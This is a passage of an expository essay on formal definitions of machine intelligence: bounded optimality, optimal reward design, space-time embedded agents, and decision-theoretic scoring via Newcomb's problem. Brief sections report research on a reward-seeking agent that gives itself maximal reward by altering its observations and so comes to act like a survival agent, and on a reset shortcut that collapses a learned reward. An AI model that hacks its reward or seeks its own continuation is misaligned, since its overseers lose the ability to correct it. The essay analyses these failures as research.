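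The sequence's lead also grew as arrival times became less regular. In a separate test that varied the spread of the gaps between letters but kept their average at 20 seconds, the sequence's performance hardly changed. When letters arrive slowly on average, most of the sequence's advantage comes from rejecting fewer of them, because it usually has at least a rough reading when the next letter arrives early.

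The 7% gain needs no extra hardware, but it comes from a simulation with an assumed accuracy curve. The program that achieves it is also the best only among programs that run ready-made networks one after another. A program whose second network could build on the first one's work might do better, but Russell and Subramanian left such programs for later research. Proofs of bounded optimality must specify the class of programs, and a narrow class makes the proof easier but the result less impressive.

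The designer also needs to know how good each rule is. If a learning algorithm supplies the rules and estimates their quality from experience, Russell and Subramanian show that its errors have a limited effect. For example, if each learned rule is within 0.05 of the best possible rule with its run time, and each estimate is within 0.02 of the rule's true quality, the resulting program falls short of the optimal one by at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09.

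### Programs that need only a faster machine

Finding the best program is probably hopeless for anything much larger than the mail sorter, and a small change in the machine could make a different program the best. Computer scientists face a similar problem with ordinary algorithms. They care whether a sorting method's running time grows as the square of the number of items or much more slowly, but they ignore small savings that depend on the particular computer.

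**Asymptotic bounded optimality** allows the same kind of slack. A program l has this property on a machine M if, for some fixed number k, l running on a machine k times as fast as M does at least as well as any other program running on M. The main version compares each program's worst result among environments of a given complexity, and the comparison only has to hold above some level of complexity. The definition can also use memory instead of speed. Russell and Subramanian describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", because it needs only a faster or larger machine. They also prove that the classical notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case, in which a correct answer is worth less the later it arrives.

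Under this weaker standard, a designer can build a program without knowing how much time it will have. The program runs a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. With the three rules, it does nothing at first, then runs r1, then r1 again, then r3. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes r3 after 2.75 seconds, and whenever the deadline falls, its answer is at least as good as the one r1 followed by r2 would have given on the original machine. If there is no deadline but the designer's utility falls with each second of delay, someone also has to specify how good an answer the program should wait for.

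On the original machine the same program is a poor choice. It would finish its second run of r1 after 4 seconds and r3 only after 11, so under the unknown deadline it would be worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for r2 alone. Asymptotic bounded optimality is therefore useful mainly in research, where people can use it to combine programs and compare methods without redoing the analysis for every computer. It does not determine which program a designer should install on one particular computer. Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with an enormous k either.

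### Should the agent have its designer's goal?

So far the designer has chosen among ready-made rules. Many programs instead learn by trying to collect reward, and the reward function is then part of the program the designer chooses.

In the **optimal reward problem**, as Singh and colleagues define it, the designer has a learning agent, a set of reward functions the agent could use, and a probability for each environment the agent might face. With each reward function, the agent produces a history of learning and acting, which the designer scores with a separate fitness function. The optimal reward function has the highest expected score. The formula is the same as for designer's value, except that only the reward part of the program varies.

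The optimal reward in their experiment with food and water differed from fitness because it penalized thirst. It also differed in an experiment where a simulated animal lived on a grid with two boxes. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening the box. Only eating raised fitness. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 time steps, so nothing the animal did in that period could directly affect its fitness.

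Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version penalized a hungry animal 0.05 per step, but only 0.01 while a box was half open. The animal therefore learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and was ready when the food appeared. An animal with the best reward based on fitness alone had to start learning at that point that opening boxes led to food.

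Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that such rewards help because they make up for an agent's limitations. They simulated a bird searching for worms in three dead-end corridors. A single worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

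The bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it saw a worm only when standing on it. It also had no memory of which corridors it had already checked, and it modeled the world as if only what it could currently see mattered. Sorg and colleagues gave it a second reward for taking an action it had not recently taken in the same place. They searched for the best balance between this reward and the reward for eating, and averaged the results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps.

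| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Limited bird, rewarded only for eating | 0.0086 |
| Bird that acts at random | 6.0 |
| Limited bird, with the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird whose goal exactly matched its designer's ate fewer than two worms in an average trial, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions not taken recently. It kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor, which is a good way for a bird that cannot remember where it has been to find worms.

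A related experiment supports the explanation. The bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the longest route required eight. With no planning, the bird moved at random and no reward could help. With eight or more steps, the designer's own goal already led to the best behaviour. At depths in between, a different reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations never benefits from a goal other than its designer's.

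These results don't show that changing the reward is the best remedy. Sorg and colleagues compared agents that differed only in their rewards, and they did not search for the best limited bird built around the designer's own goal. A little memory would also have helped, as the last row of the table shows. Finding a good reward takes work too, since the designer has to simulate the agent with many candidate rewards. Sorg, Singh and Lewis later tried, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, to improve the reward using experience the agent gains while running.

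An optimal reward is also optimal only for the environments that the designer considered. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with agents in small grid worlds. The agents received a reward for completing a task and extra reward for satisfying four artificial needs: seeing something new, picking an object up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. A computer search set twelve numbers that determined how much each need counted, how far each event satisfied it, and how fast it returned. On a task not used in the search, agents succeeded more during training with the selected reward than with the task reward alone. But they solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs with the selected reward, compared with all 20 with an earlier reward that Metoyer had designed by hand using events specific to the task.

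Metoyer then added an action that had been absent during the search. It reset all four needs without penalty, and the agent received the reward for satisfying them at once. In a task with a key and a locked door, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with the task reward alone. This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' definition, because the search had in effect given environments with a reset action a probability of zero. A designer who expects such shortcuts would have to include environments that contain them when choosing the reward.

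### A machine that nothing can touch

The reset action changed the agent's needs, which are part of the machinery that produces its reward. Russell and Subramanian's definitions don't allow for such changes inside the machine, because the machine M is a fixed interpreter that works the same way at every step, and the environment can influence the program only through observations.

The chip in the mail sorter might overheat when it runs the longer networks for hours, and begin to misread its memory. In the formula, the only drawback of a longer network is that it takes more time to run. The designer could count the damage as lost utility, but the formula would still describe a program running on an intact chip. It also couldn't describe a technician who replaces the program, or a program that earns enough money for its owner to buy a faster computer.

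Orseau and Ring think it reasonable to read bounded optimality as covering programs that rewrite their own code. Even on that reading, the machine runs the computation outside the environment, and nothing in the environment can alter the code or the machine. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could change its memory or its computer. A real computer is a physical object in the same world as the letters it sorts, and things in that world can slow it down, damage it or switch it off.

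## How can a program be valued when it is part of the world it acts on?

If heat can corrupt the mail sorter's memory, the designer has to predict what will happen to the program as well as what the program will do. Orseau and Ring worked out a formula for this in three steps. They began with a program on a protected machine, then let the environment rewrite the program, and finally let the environment run it. They call the result space-time embedded intelligence because the program shares both storage ("space") and computation ("time") with its environment.

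An **embedded program** is part of the world it acts on, which stores it, computes it and can alter it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI, which is not embedded, to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". Embedded agents are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts, so they can improve themselves and the world may contain copies of them.

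### A program that rewrites itself

A designer who used Legg and Hutter's measure as a blueprint would build AIXI, which would compute forever without taking an action. Orseau and Ring therefore added limits like those in bounded optimality. At each step, the program has a fixed amount of computation and L bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data.

Within those limits, the program πₜ reads the latest observation and returns an action along with a new program, πₜ₊₁, to run at the next step. If it doesn't finish in time, the machine uses default values. The new program may be the same as the old one, or it may differ only in having the latest observation written into it, which is how such a program remembers anything. Programs may also choose at random. The value of πₜ after a history h of actions and observations is

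V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) × Σ ρ(o′ | h, a) × [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

The first sum is over every action a and new program πₜ₊₁ that the program might return, and πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) is the probability that it returns them after the latest observation o. The second sum is over every possible next observation o′, and ρ(o′ | h, a) is its probability. The history h′ is h with a and o′ added, u(h′) is its utility, and γₜ is the weight the designer gives to step t. The last term is the value of everything still to come, so the formula is recursive.

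Orseau and Ring suggest that ρ should cover all computable environments, as AIXI's starting weights do, but that the designer should adjust it to reflect everything people know about the world. No computer could then find the optimal program by evaluating the formula, though the program itself would be an ordinary one that fits on the machine.

### A world that can rewrite the program

Next, Orseau and Ring moved the program's code and memory into the environment. The program now only proposes its successor, π′, and the environment determines the program πₜ₊₁ that runs next. For example, the mail sorter might propose to continue unchanged, but a technician might install an upgrade.

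Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary. The environment can write what the program observes directly into its memory, and can read its actions from there. If h now records all the programs so far, both proposed and actual, the value becomes

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′) × Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, π′) × [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

A device outside the world still does the program's computing, instantly and without limit. But the program can now, in principle, predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring say AIXI cannot make such predictions even in principle. Neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves the change is an improvement.

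A program whose memory is part of the world also can't be sure that its memories are true. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, showed that an agent can detect some forgeries. If its memory records an action it would never have taken, something has altered the record. But suppose the environment lets an agent gather ten new memories, erases the last five, and changes the last remaining observation. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, so the agent has no reason to suspect tampering, and the environment can do this repeatedly.

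### A world that runs the program

No real program has more computing power than the world around it can supply. In the last step, Orseau and Ring therefore let the environment do the program's computing. The factor πₜ(π′), which gave the probability of what the program would propose, becomes another prediction about the environment. Both factors now describe the same process, so they merge into one:

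V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ, and the symbols mean the following:

- π₁ is the initial program, which the designer installs.
- πₜ is what the program has become by step t, including its memory. Orseau and Ring call it a policy, but it is a string of bits stored in the world.
- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the world produces πₜ after the earlier states.
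- u(π₁…πₜ) is the utility of the history up to step t, from 0 to 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. All the weights together add up to 1, so the total value also lies between 0 and 1.
- V(π₁…πₜ) is the expected utility still to come, with the same weights.

The formula contains only the program's states, so it seems to leave out the letters and the bins. Orseau and Ring deal with this by letting πₜ cover more than the original program after the first step. It can then cover whatever part of the world the designer cares about, including the entire environment.

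The best program is the π₁ with the highest V(π₁) among those no longer than L, the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. Length is the only limit left. The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because ρ already includes how fast the world runs the program, or on later memory, because a program might gain or lose storage. But without L, nothing in the formula would restrict what the designer may install at the start, and the best program could be infinitely long, because a longer program could always contain prepared responses to more situations. Hibbard notes that the limit is unnecessary in a finite world, which would have room for only finitely many programs.

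Suppose the mail sorter's designer cares equally about the next two days and not at all about later ones, so each day has a weight of 1/2. A slow program has a utility of 0.8 each day and never damages the chip. A fast program has a utility of 1 while it is intact, but each day there is a 0.3 chance that heat corrupts its code, after which it sorts nothing.

If the fast program is intact after the first day, the second day adds 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35 to its expected value. If it isn't, the second day adds nothing. Its value at the start is 0.7 × (1/2 + 0.35) = 0.595, compared with 0.8 for the slow program. The fast program would be the better choice only if the daily chance of damage were below about 0.14. A technician who reinstalled the original code after any damage would be part of ρ, as the heat is. The second day would then add 0.35 whether or not the program was damaged on the first day,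 and the fast program would be worth 0.70.

### Who makes the choice?

AIXI's formula maximizes over actions at every step, whereas Orseau and Ring's final equation maximizes only once, over the initial program π₁. Everything the program does afterwards results from the environment's computations on the program's bits. When the mail sorter compares two bins and selects one, its selection follows from its code, its inputs and the physics of the chip. Orseau and Ring therefore attribute genuine choice only to the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers.

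Orseau and Ring also acknowledge that the programmers are part of the environment. If the model started a year earlier, the programmers' decision would be another result of the world's computation. The equation treats π₁ as open because the designer is still comparing candidates, and treats everything later as something to predict. It therefore doesn't show that programmers are free in some deeper sense than programs are. Orseau and Ring also ask, but don't answer, what kind of world was most likely to have produced a given program. A model that started earlier could help answer that question.

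The functions u and γ determine which program is best, but the designer applies them from outside, as in bounded optimality. The best program need not contain either function. For instance, the forgetful bird ate far more worms when its goal differed from its designer's.

The same approach avoids a problem of self-reference. When an embedded program calculates the effects of its actions, the calculation also changes the world because it uses time and electricity. A complete prediction would therefore have to include the act of predicting. The equation gives each candidate program a value without requiring the program to solve this problem. The best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works best in its environment.

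### A pattern that has to survive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rule. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either live or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns stay the same, while others, called gliders, travel across the grid and can destroy what they hit.

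π₁ is the initial state of a square of cells, which the designer chooses. With a limit of 100 bits, the square could be 10 by 10 cells, which allows about 10^30 starting patterns. The cells outside the square may be in any state. The square contains a critical pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. Utility is 1 at each step while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 once it doesn't. The best π₁ is the starting square that preserves the heart for the longest expected time.

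If no gliders ever arrived from outside, a two-by-two block of live cells would be enough, because it never changes when left alone. If gliders may arrive, the rest of the square has to protect the heart. Orseau and Ring suggest that a large enough square might need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. They do not construct such a pattern, so the example shows what kind of pattern the equation would reward, but not that anyone can find one.

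The rules of the Game of Life don't mark any cells as the agent. The heart may drift out of the original square, and cells from outside may become part of whatever protects it. The designer could also drop the heart and count live cells across the whole grid. Orseau and Ring say their framework can be used to ask formally where an agent ends and what it means for one to die, but they don't answer these questions.

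Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an earlier survival agent with a stricter goal. Its utility was 1 only while its code was exactly the same as at the start, so a version that rewrote itself for the better would have scored zero. Ring and Orseau argued that in some environments such an agent stops exploring. For example, an environment might delete the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restore it. Once the agent considers this probable enough, it never takes the action again, so it would not find out if the deletions had stopped.

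Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks reward and can alter its own observations. It can give itself the maximum reward at every step, as long as nothing changes its code. They showed that, in a simplified case, the best such agent behaves exactly like the best survival agent. The designer never asked for survival, but the agent needs it to keep collecting reward.

### Worlds that punish one program

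Once a program's code is in the environment, the environment can treat that program differently from all others. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run.

Under the dogmatic prior, an agent loses all reward if it departs from some favoured policy, so it could avoid the penalty by following that policy. But when the environment inspects code, copying another program's behaviour does not help, because two programs that take identical actions can receive opposite rewards.

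Researchers had already found that long-run guarantees are hard to obtain even for an agent outside its environment. According to Leike and Hutter, Orseau had shown that AIXI doesn't eventually act optimally in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proved that some other agents do so in a weak sense, which allows exploration to continue forever if it becomes rarer. The result covers deterministic computable environments and some ways of discounting future reward, and none of the agents is computable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent that meets a stronger standard if it looks only a limited distance ahead.

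These guarantees are weaker than they seem. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives no reward afterwards counts as optimal in the long run, because no later action could have helped. The guarantees also assume that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. A punishing environment violates that assumption, because it would give full reward to a different program in the same position.

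A program might escape punishment by rewriting itself if the environment checked only its current code, but it could not if the environment kept a record of π₁ and punished everything descended from it. Orseau and Ring leave open whether the rewritten program would still be the same agent.

An environment that can alter an agent's memory can deny reward to every deterministic program without singling one out. In Orseau and Ring's companion paper, the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives a reward only if the agent acts differently from the way it acted on the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing when its memory is the same, so it never receives a reward. An agent that tosses a coin between two actions is rewarded about half the time, so it would do better than AIXI, which is deterministic.

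One response is to exclude such cases as unfair. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a theory of rational choice, grants that for any decision procedure, someone can design a dilemma that punishes it. It suggests comparing theories only on fair problems, in which outcomes depend on what agents do and not on why they do it, but it doesn't define fairness precisely. The restriction makes sense for comparing theories, but a designer can't always use it. A real website might block one particular program whatever that program does, and the designer would then get nothing from running it.

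Because some environments punish particular programs, no program is best in every world, but the designer can still choose the one that is best on average under a particular ρ. Suppose program P has a value of 0.8 in ordinary worlds and program Q has a value of 0.7, but there is some chance of a world where P has a value of 0 and Q has a value of 1. P remains the better choice as long as that chance is below 1 in 11. If a world where P has a value of 1 and Q has a value of 0 is equally likely, the two possibilities cancel out and P stays ahead.

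### The Heating Up game

An environment can respond to more than a program's actions, even without inspecting its code. In the Heating Up game, which Soares devised, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash, a calculation designed to be easy in one direction and extremely hard in the other. The box contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes, whatever action the agent then takes.

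Soares argues that no model that pairs an agent with a separate environment captures this game. Two programs might both take action X, one after an enormous calculation and the other because the answer was already in its memory. Legg and Hutter's formula gives them the same score, although only the first risks overheating.

Treating heat as another action wouldn't solve the problem, because a policy could then combine X with "produce no heat", even if no existing computer could reverse the hash without getting hot. Bounded optimality comes closer to solving it, because it excludes programs that the machine cannot run in time. But its environment still receives only actions, and a program sends empty actions both while it calculates and while it sits idle, so the thermometer would read the same in both cases.

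In the embedded equation, the program, the heat and the box all belong to the world that ρ describes. Soares gives no probabilities, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose utility equals the number of prizes. A program that takes action P is worth 1. A program that tries to take all ten prizes is worth

10 × (1 − q)

where q is the designer's probability that its heat will destroy the box. The two values are equal when q is 0.9. Below that, the designer should install the program that goes for ten prizes, and above it the program that takes one.

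The designer's best choice depends on the hardware as well as the code. If q is 0.95, the ten-prize program is worth 0.5 and the designer should settle for one prize. A better fan that lowered q to 0.8 would raise the same program's value to 2. A more careful program might monitor the machine's temperature and take the single prize if the calculation made the machine too hot. If it always detected overheating in time, and had to give up with probability q, it would be worth 10 × (1 − q) + q. That is 1.45 when q is 0.95, more than either of the other programs. Soares emphasises that whether such a program is possible depends on the machine and the box.

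### How the three formulas compare

Legg and Hutter's measure, bounded optimality, and Orseau and Ring's equation all use a weighted sum of some measure of success, but differ in what each term contains.

| | Legg and Hutter | Bounded optimality | Space-time embedded intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has a value | A policy π | A program l on a machine M | An initial program π₁ |
| Weights | 2^(−K(E)) for each environment | The designer's probability p(E) for each environment | The probability ρ of each later state of the world |
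| Success | Total reward | Utility U of the whole history | Utility u at each step, weighted by γₜ |
| What runs the program | Not specified | M, outside the environment | The environment |
| Can the environment alter the program? | No | No | Yes |
| Limit on candidates | None | What M can run | Length of π₁, at most L bits |

The embedded equation can give the same ranking as bounded optimality if nothing in the world can reach the program and its chip always runs at the same speed. The designer must also use the same probabilities, and U must be expressible as a sum over time steps. The embedded equation becomes useful when these conditions fail.

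The embedded equation's generality also has drawbacks. Russell and Subramanian's formulas keep the program, the machine and the environment separate, so a designer can study one while holding the others fixed. In the embedded equation, ρ contains all three. Orseau and Ring concede that this could be a step backward for AI with a narrow purpose, because the equation hides the exchange of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter think the equation may assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

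### Later uses

Leuenberger (2017) applied the equation to people in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, first drafted in 2014. Each πₜ becomes the state of a brain, and its utility is the pleasure minus the suffering in that brain at that moment. Leuenberger replaced ρ with probabilities that favour short programs, then updated them on the person's present state of mind.

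One application is the simulation argument, which holds that if most minds like ours are simulated, we are probably simulated. Leuenberger objects that this counts every mind equally. In the revised formula, a group of minds counts for less if picking them out of a complete description of the universe takes a longer program. For example, suppose there are 1,000 simulated minds for every biological one, but picking out a simulated mind takes 20 extra bits. Each simulated mind then counts about a millionth as much as a biological one, and the chance of being simulated falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%.

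Leuenberger uses similar weights to ask whether a person survives teleportation and how much a rational person should care about others. Nobody can calculate the real weights yet. This use of the equation also leaves out the designer, because nobody selects π₁ and the utility belongs to the mind under study.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, keep the embedded agent but replace the designer's utility with an objective they call "interactivity". They model the agent as a finite region of a world, such as the Game of Life, that follows the same local rule everywhere. They prove that the usual division between agent and environment reappears if the region's boundary consists exactly of the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent's size limits what it can do, so the model needs no separate limit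 on memory or computing time. Interactivity is higher when an agent keeps finding complex new behaviour that it can learn to predict. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers a program in the designer's position. Before installing its own next version, the program has to predict how that version will behave, just as a programmer does. In the paper's model, one component suggests an action, which may include rewriting the program, and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. The program follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid.

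A problem arises when the suggestion is to install a successor that works in the same way. To prove that this is safe, the program must prove that whatever its successor proves is true. A consistent logical system strong enough for this work cannot prove that everything it proves is true, by theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. The program therefore cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

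Simply letting the program trust its successor leads to a different failure. Suppose its goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting looks safe. Every successor reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, each successor uses a slightly weaker logical system than its predecessor, so a program that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. The second allows rewrites to continue indefinitely but works only for certain kinds of statement, such as a claim that the program will avoid some disaster up to any given time.

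## Does the score depend on how the designer's decision is evaluated?

A designer who compares two programs will install only one, so at least one score describes something that never happens. To calculate that score, the designer has to suppose that the program is installed and work out what the world would then be like. Decision theorists disagree about how to do this, and Kosoy's posts brought this disagreement into the measurement of intelligence.

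### What the designer already knows

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* builds on Orseau and Ring's embedded equation, in which the world stores and runs the program. Kosoy found the equation too general unless something restricts ρ, the probabilities of the world's later states. She restricts it with a tentative model of the world, which might contain only the machine's rules and leave its inputs unrestricted, or might also describe the machine's surroundings.

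The probabilities start from Solomonoff's weights, which favour worlds that a short program can generate. Kosoy then adjusts them as if someone had watched the world obey the model for t steps, so a larger t represents more confidence in the model. She recommends a detailed model and a simple reference machine, and argues that the choice of machine matters less as the model becomes more detailed. That seems right for ordinary machines. But a machine like Hibbard's gives half the weight to one chosen environment, and a more detailed model would not help if that environment also obeyed the model.

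### Evidence and intervention

Kosoy's **evidential score** takes the installed program as a piece of evidence. It asks what utility to expect on learning that the machine contains program P. The **causal score** instead imagines a "divine intervention" that puts P into the machine at time t, whatever the world's earlier history would have put there. In the notation used for designer's value, the two scores are

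Evidential score of P = Σ p(E | P) × U(P, E)

Causal score of P = Σ p(E) × U(P, E)

Here p(E | P) is the probability of environment E given that the machine contains P. Designer's value has the same form as the causal score, as long as E describes only things that the choice of program cannot affect.

The two scores differ when some programs are more common in some worlds than in others. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in a rich world or a poor one, and some natural process loads it with either program Q or program R.

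| World | Utility with Q | Utility with R | Chance of finding Q | Chance of finding R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

R does better than Q by 0.1 in both worlds, so its causal score is also higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.50 for Q. But finding Q in the machine makes it 90% likely that the world is rich, while finding R makes it only 10% likely. The evidential score is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for Q and 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 for R.

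Kosoy objects that the evidential score can give a program credit for the sort of world that tends to contain it. She later gave the example of pink unicorns that are worth a great deal of utility and happen to be fond of one particular program. A human programmer is unlikely to make this mistake, because someone who has just typed in a program knows that unicorns had nothing to do with it. The problem is more serious when the "designer" is evolution, since the environment does help determine which DNA exists.

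The causal score has the opposite fault, because it gives a program no credit for drawing conclusions from its own construction. An animal that notices its own thick fur, for example, can infer that its ancestors probably lived somewhere cold. The causal score treats a program as if a divine intervention had created it, and if an animal had been created that way, its fur would not be evidence of anything. But Kosoy's main objection was that the causal score favours the wrong programs in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

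### Newcomb's problem

An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The machine can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted one-boxing. The designer can install a program that one-boxes or one that two-boxes, and utility is the amount of money the machine collects.

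The evidential scores are

- One-boxing program: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing program: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

The causal scores depend on when the predictor acts. Suppose it reads the installed code and then fills the box. Installing the one-boxing program then causes the million to be there with probability 0.99, so the causal scores are also $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Once the program is running, the box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes would gain an extra $1,000. But a program that took both for this reason would be a two-boxing program, and the predictor would have read that in its code. A designer who evaluates the installation causally should therefore install a program that does not reason causally when it reaches the boxes.

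Suppose the predictor filled the box before the designer chose a program, by forecasting the designer's choice. Intervening at the time of installation can't change what is in the box. If the probability that the box is full is p, the one-boxing program is worth p × $1,000,000 and the two-boxing program is worth $1,000 more. If p is one half, the scores are $500,000 and $501,000. The evidential scores are still $990,000 and $11,000, because the designer's choice is still good evidence of the forecast.

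Kosoy's objection concerns this second case. Defenders of causal reasoning can answer that the two-boxing program collects $1,000 more, whatever the box contains. But designers who accept that argument will average $11,000, while those who reject it will average $990,000.

### An agent whose own actions are evidence

An agent can also reason evidentially without being designed to. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world, so it learns only from its percepts, each of which is an observation together with a reward. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. This is the most direct way to make AIXI's behaviour part of the world it models.

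With this change, joint AIXI treats each of its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses have equal weight and give an action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, taking that action shifts the odds between them to nine to one, before joint AIXI observes any result. Joint AIXI evaluates each possible action using the weights it would have after taking it, so it can prefer an action merely because agents in rich worlds tend to take it. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as "a kind of sequential action evidential decision theory".

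Joint AIXI conditions on its next action but not on the actions it intends to take afterwards, which Wyeth and Hutter consider somewhat short-sighted. Kosoy's evidential score is similar but conditions on a whole program at once.

Joint AIXI can also have trouble learning. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter examined, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never comes to assign this rule a reliably high probability. No computer program could generate such a sequence, and they do not know whether joint AIXI ever would.

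They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the model's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs behind them stop producing output. Rescaling lets the model learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does. Whether it also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

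Another variant keeps the hypotheses that predict actions but adjusts their weights only by how well they predicted the percepts that followed, so an action alone is no longer evidence. Wyeth and Hutter say this mixture seems to give weight to both causal and evidential theories while judging them by causal standards.

### Supposing what a calculation returns

Kosoy wanted a score that would ignore the unicorns and still favour one-boxing, so he turned to updateless decision theory, which treats a decision as the result of a calculation that may run in several places. If the predictor forecast the designer's choice by running a copy of the designer's reasoning, then supposing that the reasoning leads to one-boxing means supposing that the copy also leads to one-boxing.

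Only someone who has not worked out which program the designer will install can consistently suppose that the designer installs a different one. A complete description of the world's laws and chance events determines the designer's choice. Someone who had worked out that the designer will install the one-boxing program would contradict themselves by supposing anything else, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

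*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* expresses the ignorance as a limit on computing time. Kosoy compares two estimates of utility, each the best possible within T steps of computation. Both start from the full description of the world, but only one also uses the information that the program is P. This information adds nothing if T is very large, because the calculation could have discovered it anyway, or if T is very small, because there is no time to use it. Knowing the program helps most at an intermediate time limit, T*, which is long enough to predict what P would lead to but too short to predict P itself.

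A program then counts as maximally intelligent if it is the best choice, by estimates made at T*, for the kind of universe that gives rise to it. This is a test for the best program, not a score. Kosoy thought it made no sense to compare the sizes of the gains from different programs, and was unsure how to rate programs that fall short of the maximum. She also had not shown that any program passes the test.

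The table compares the three approaches in three versions of Newcomb's problem. Each cell gives the value of the one-boxing program, then the value of the two-boxing program. The updateless figures are for a designer who knows enough to follow the consequences of each program but has not yet worked out which one to install. Where the contents of the box do not depend on the supposition, the box has an even chance of being full.

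| How the predictor makes its forecast | Evidential | Causal | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the installed code | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Ran a copy of the designer's reasoning beforehand | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Noticed beforehand a trait that goes with one choice | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |

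In the last row, the predictor might know that designers from one town nearly always choose one-boxing. If we suppose that the designer's reasoning comes out differently, the designer still grew up in the same town, so the updateless score treats this case the same way as the unicorn case.

Identifying a decision with a calculation also causes problems. *Identity and quining in UDT* objects that whoever builds an AI knows where it is, for example inside a particular robot, and has no reason to let it mistake itself for something else with the same source code. Suppose a predictor always simulates one famous one-boxing program, whichever program the designer installs, so that the closed box is full with probability 0.99. The famous program would earn $990,000 on average, and a crude program that takes both boxes would earn $991,000. The famous program might find its own code inside the predictor,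 conclude that its choice controls the contents of the box, and leave the $1,000 behind. An updateless designer would install the crude program, because the predictor contains no copy of the designer's reasoning. Scoring programs by a decision theory is therefore different from installing a program that follows that theory.

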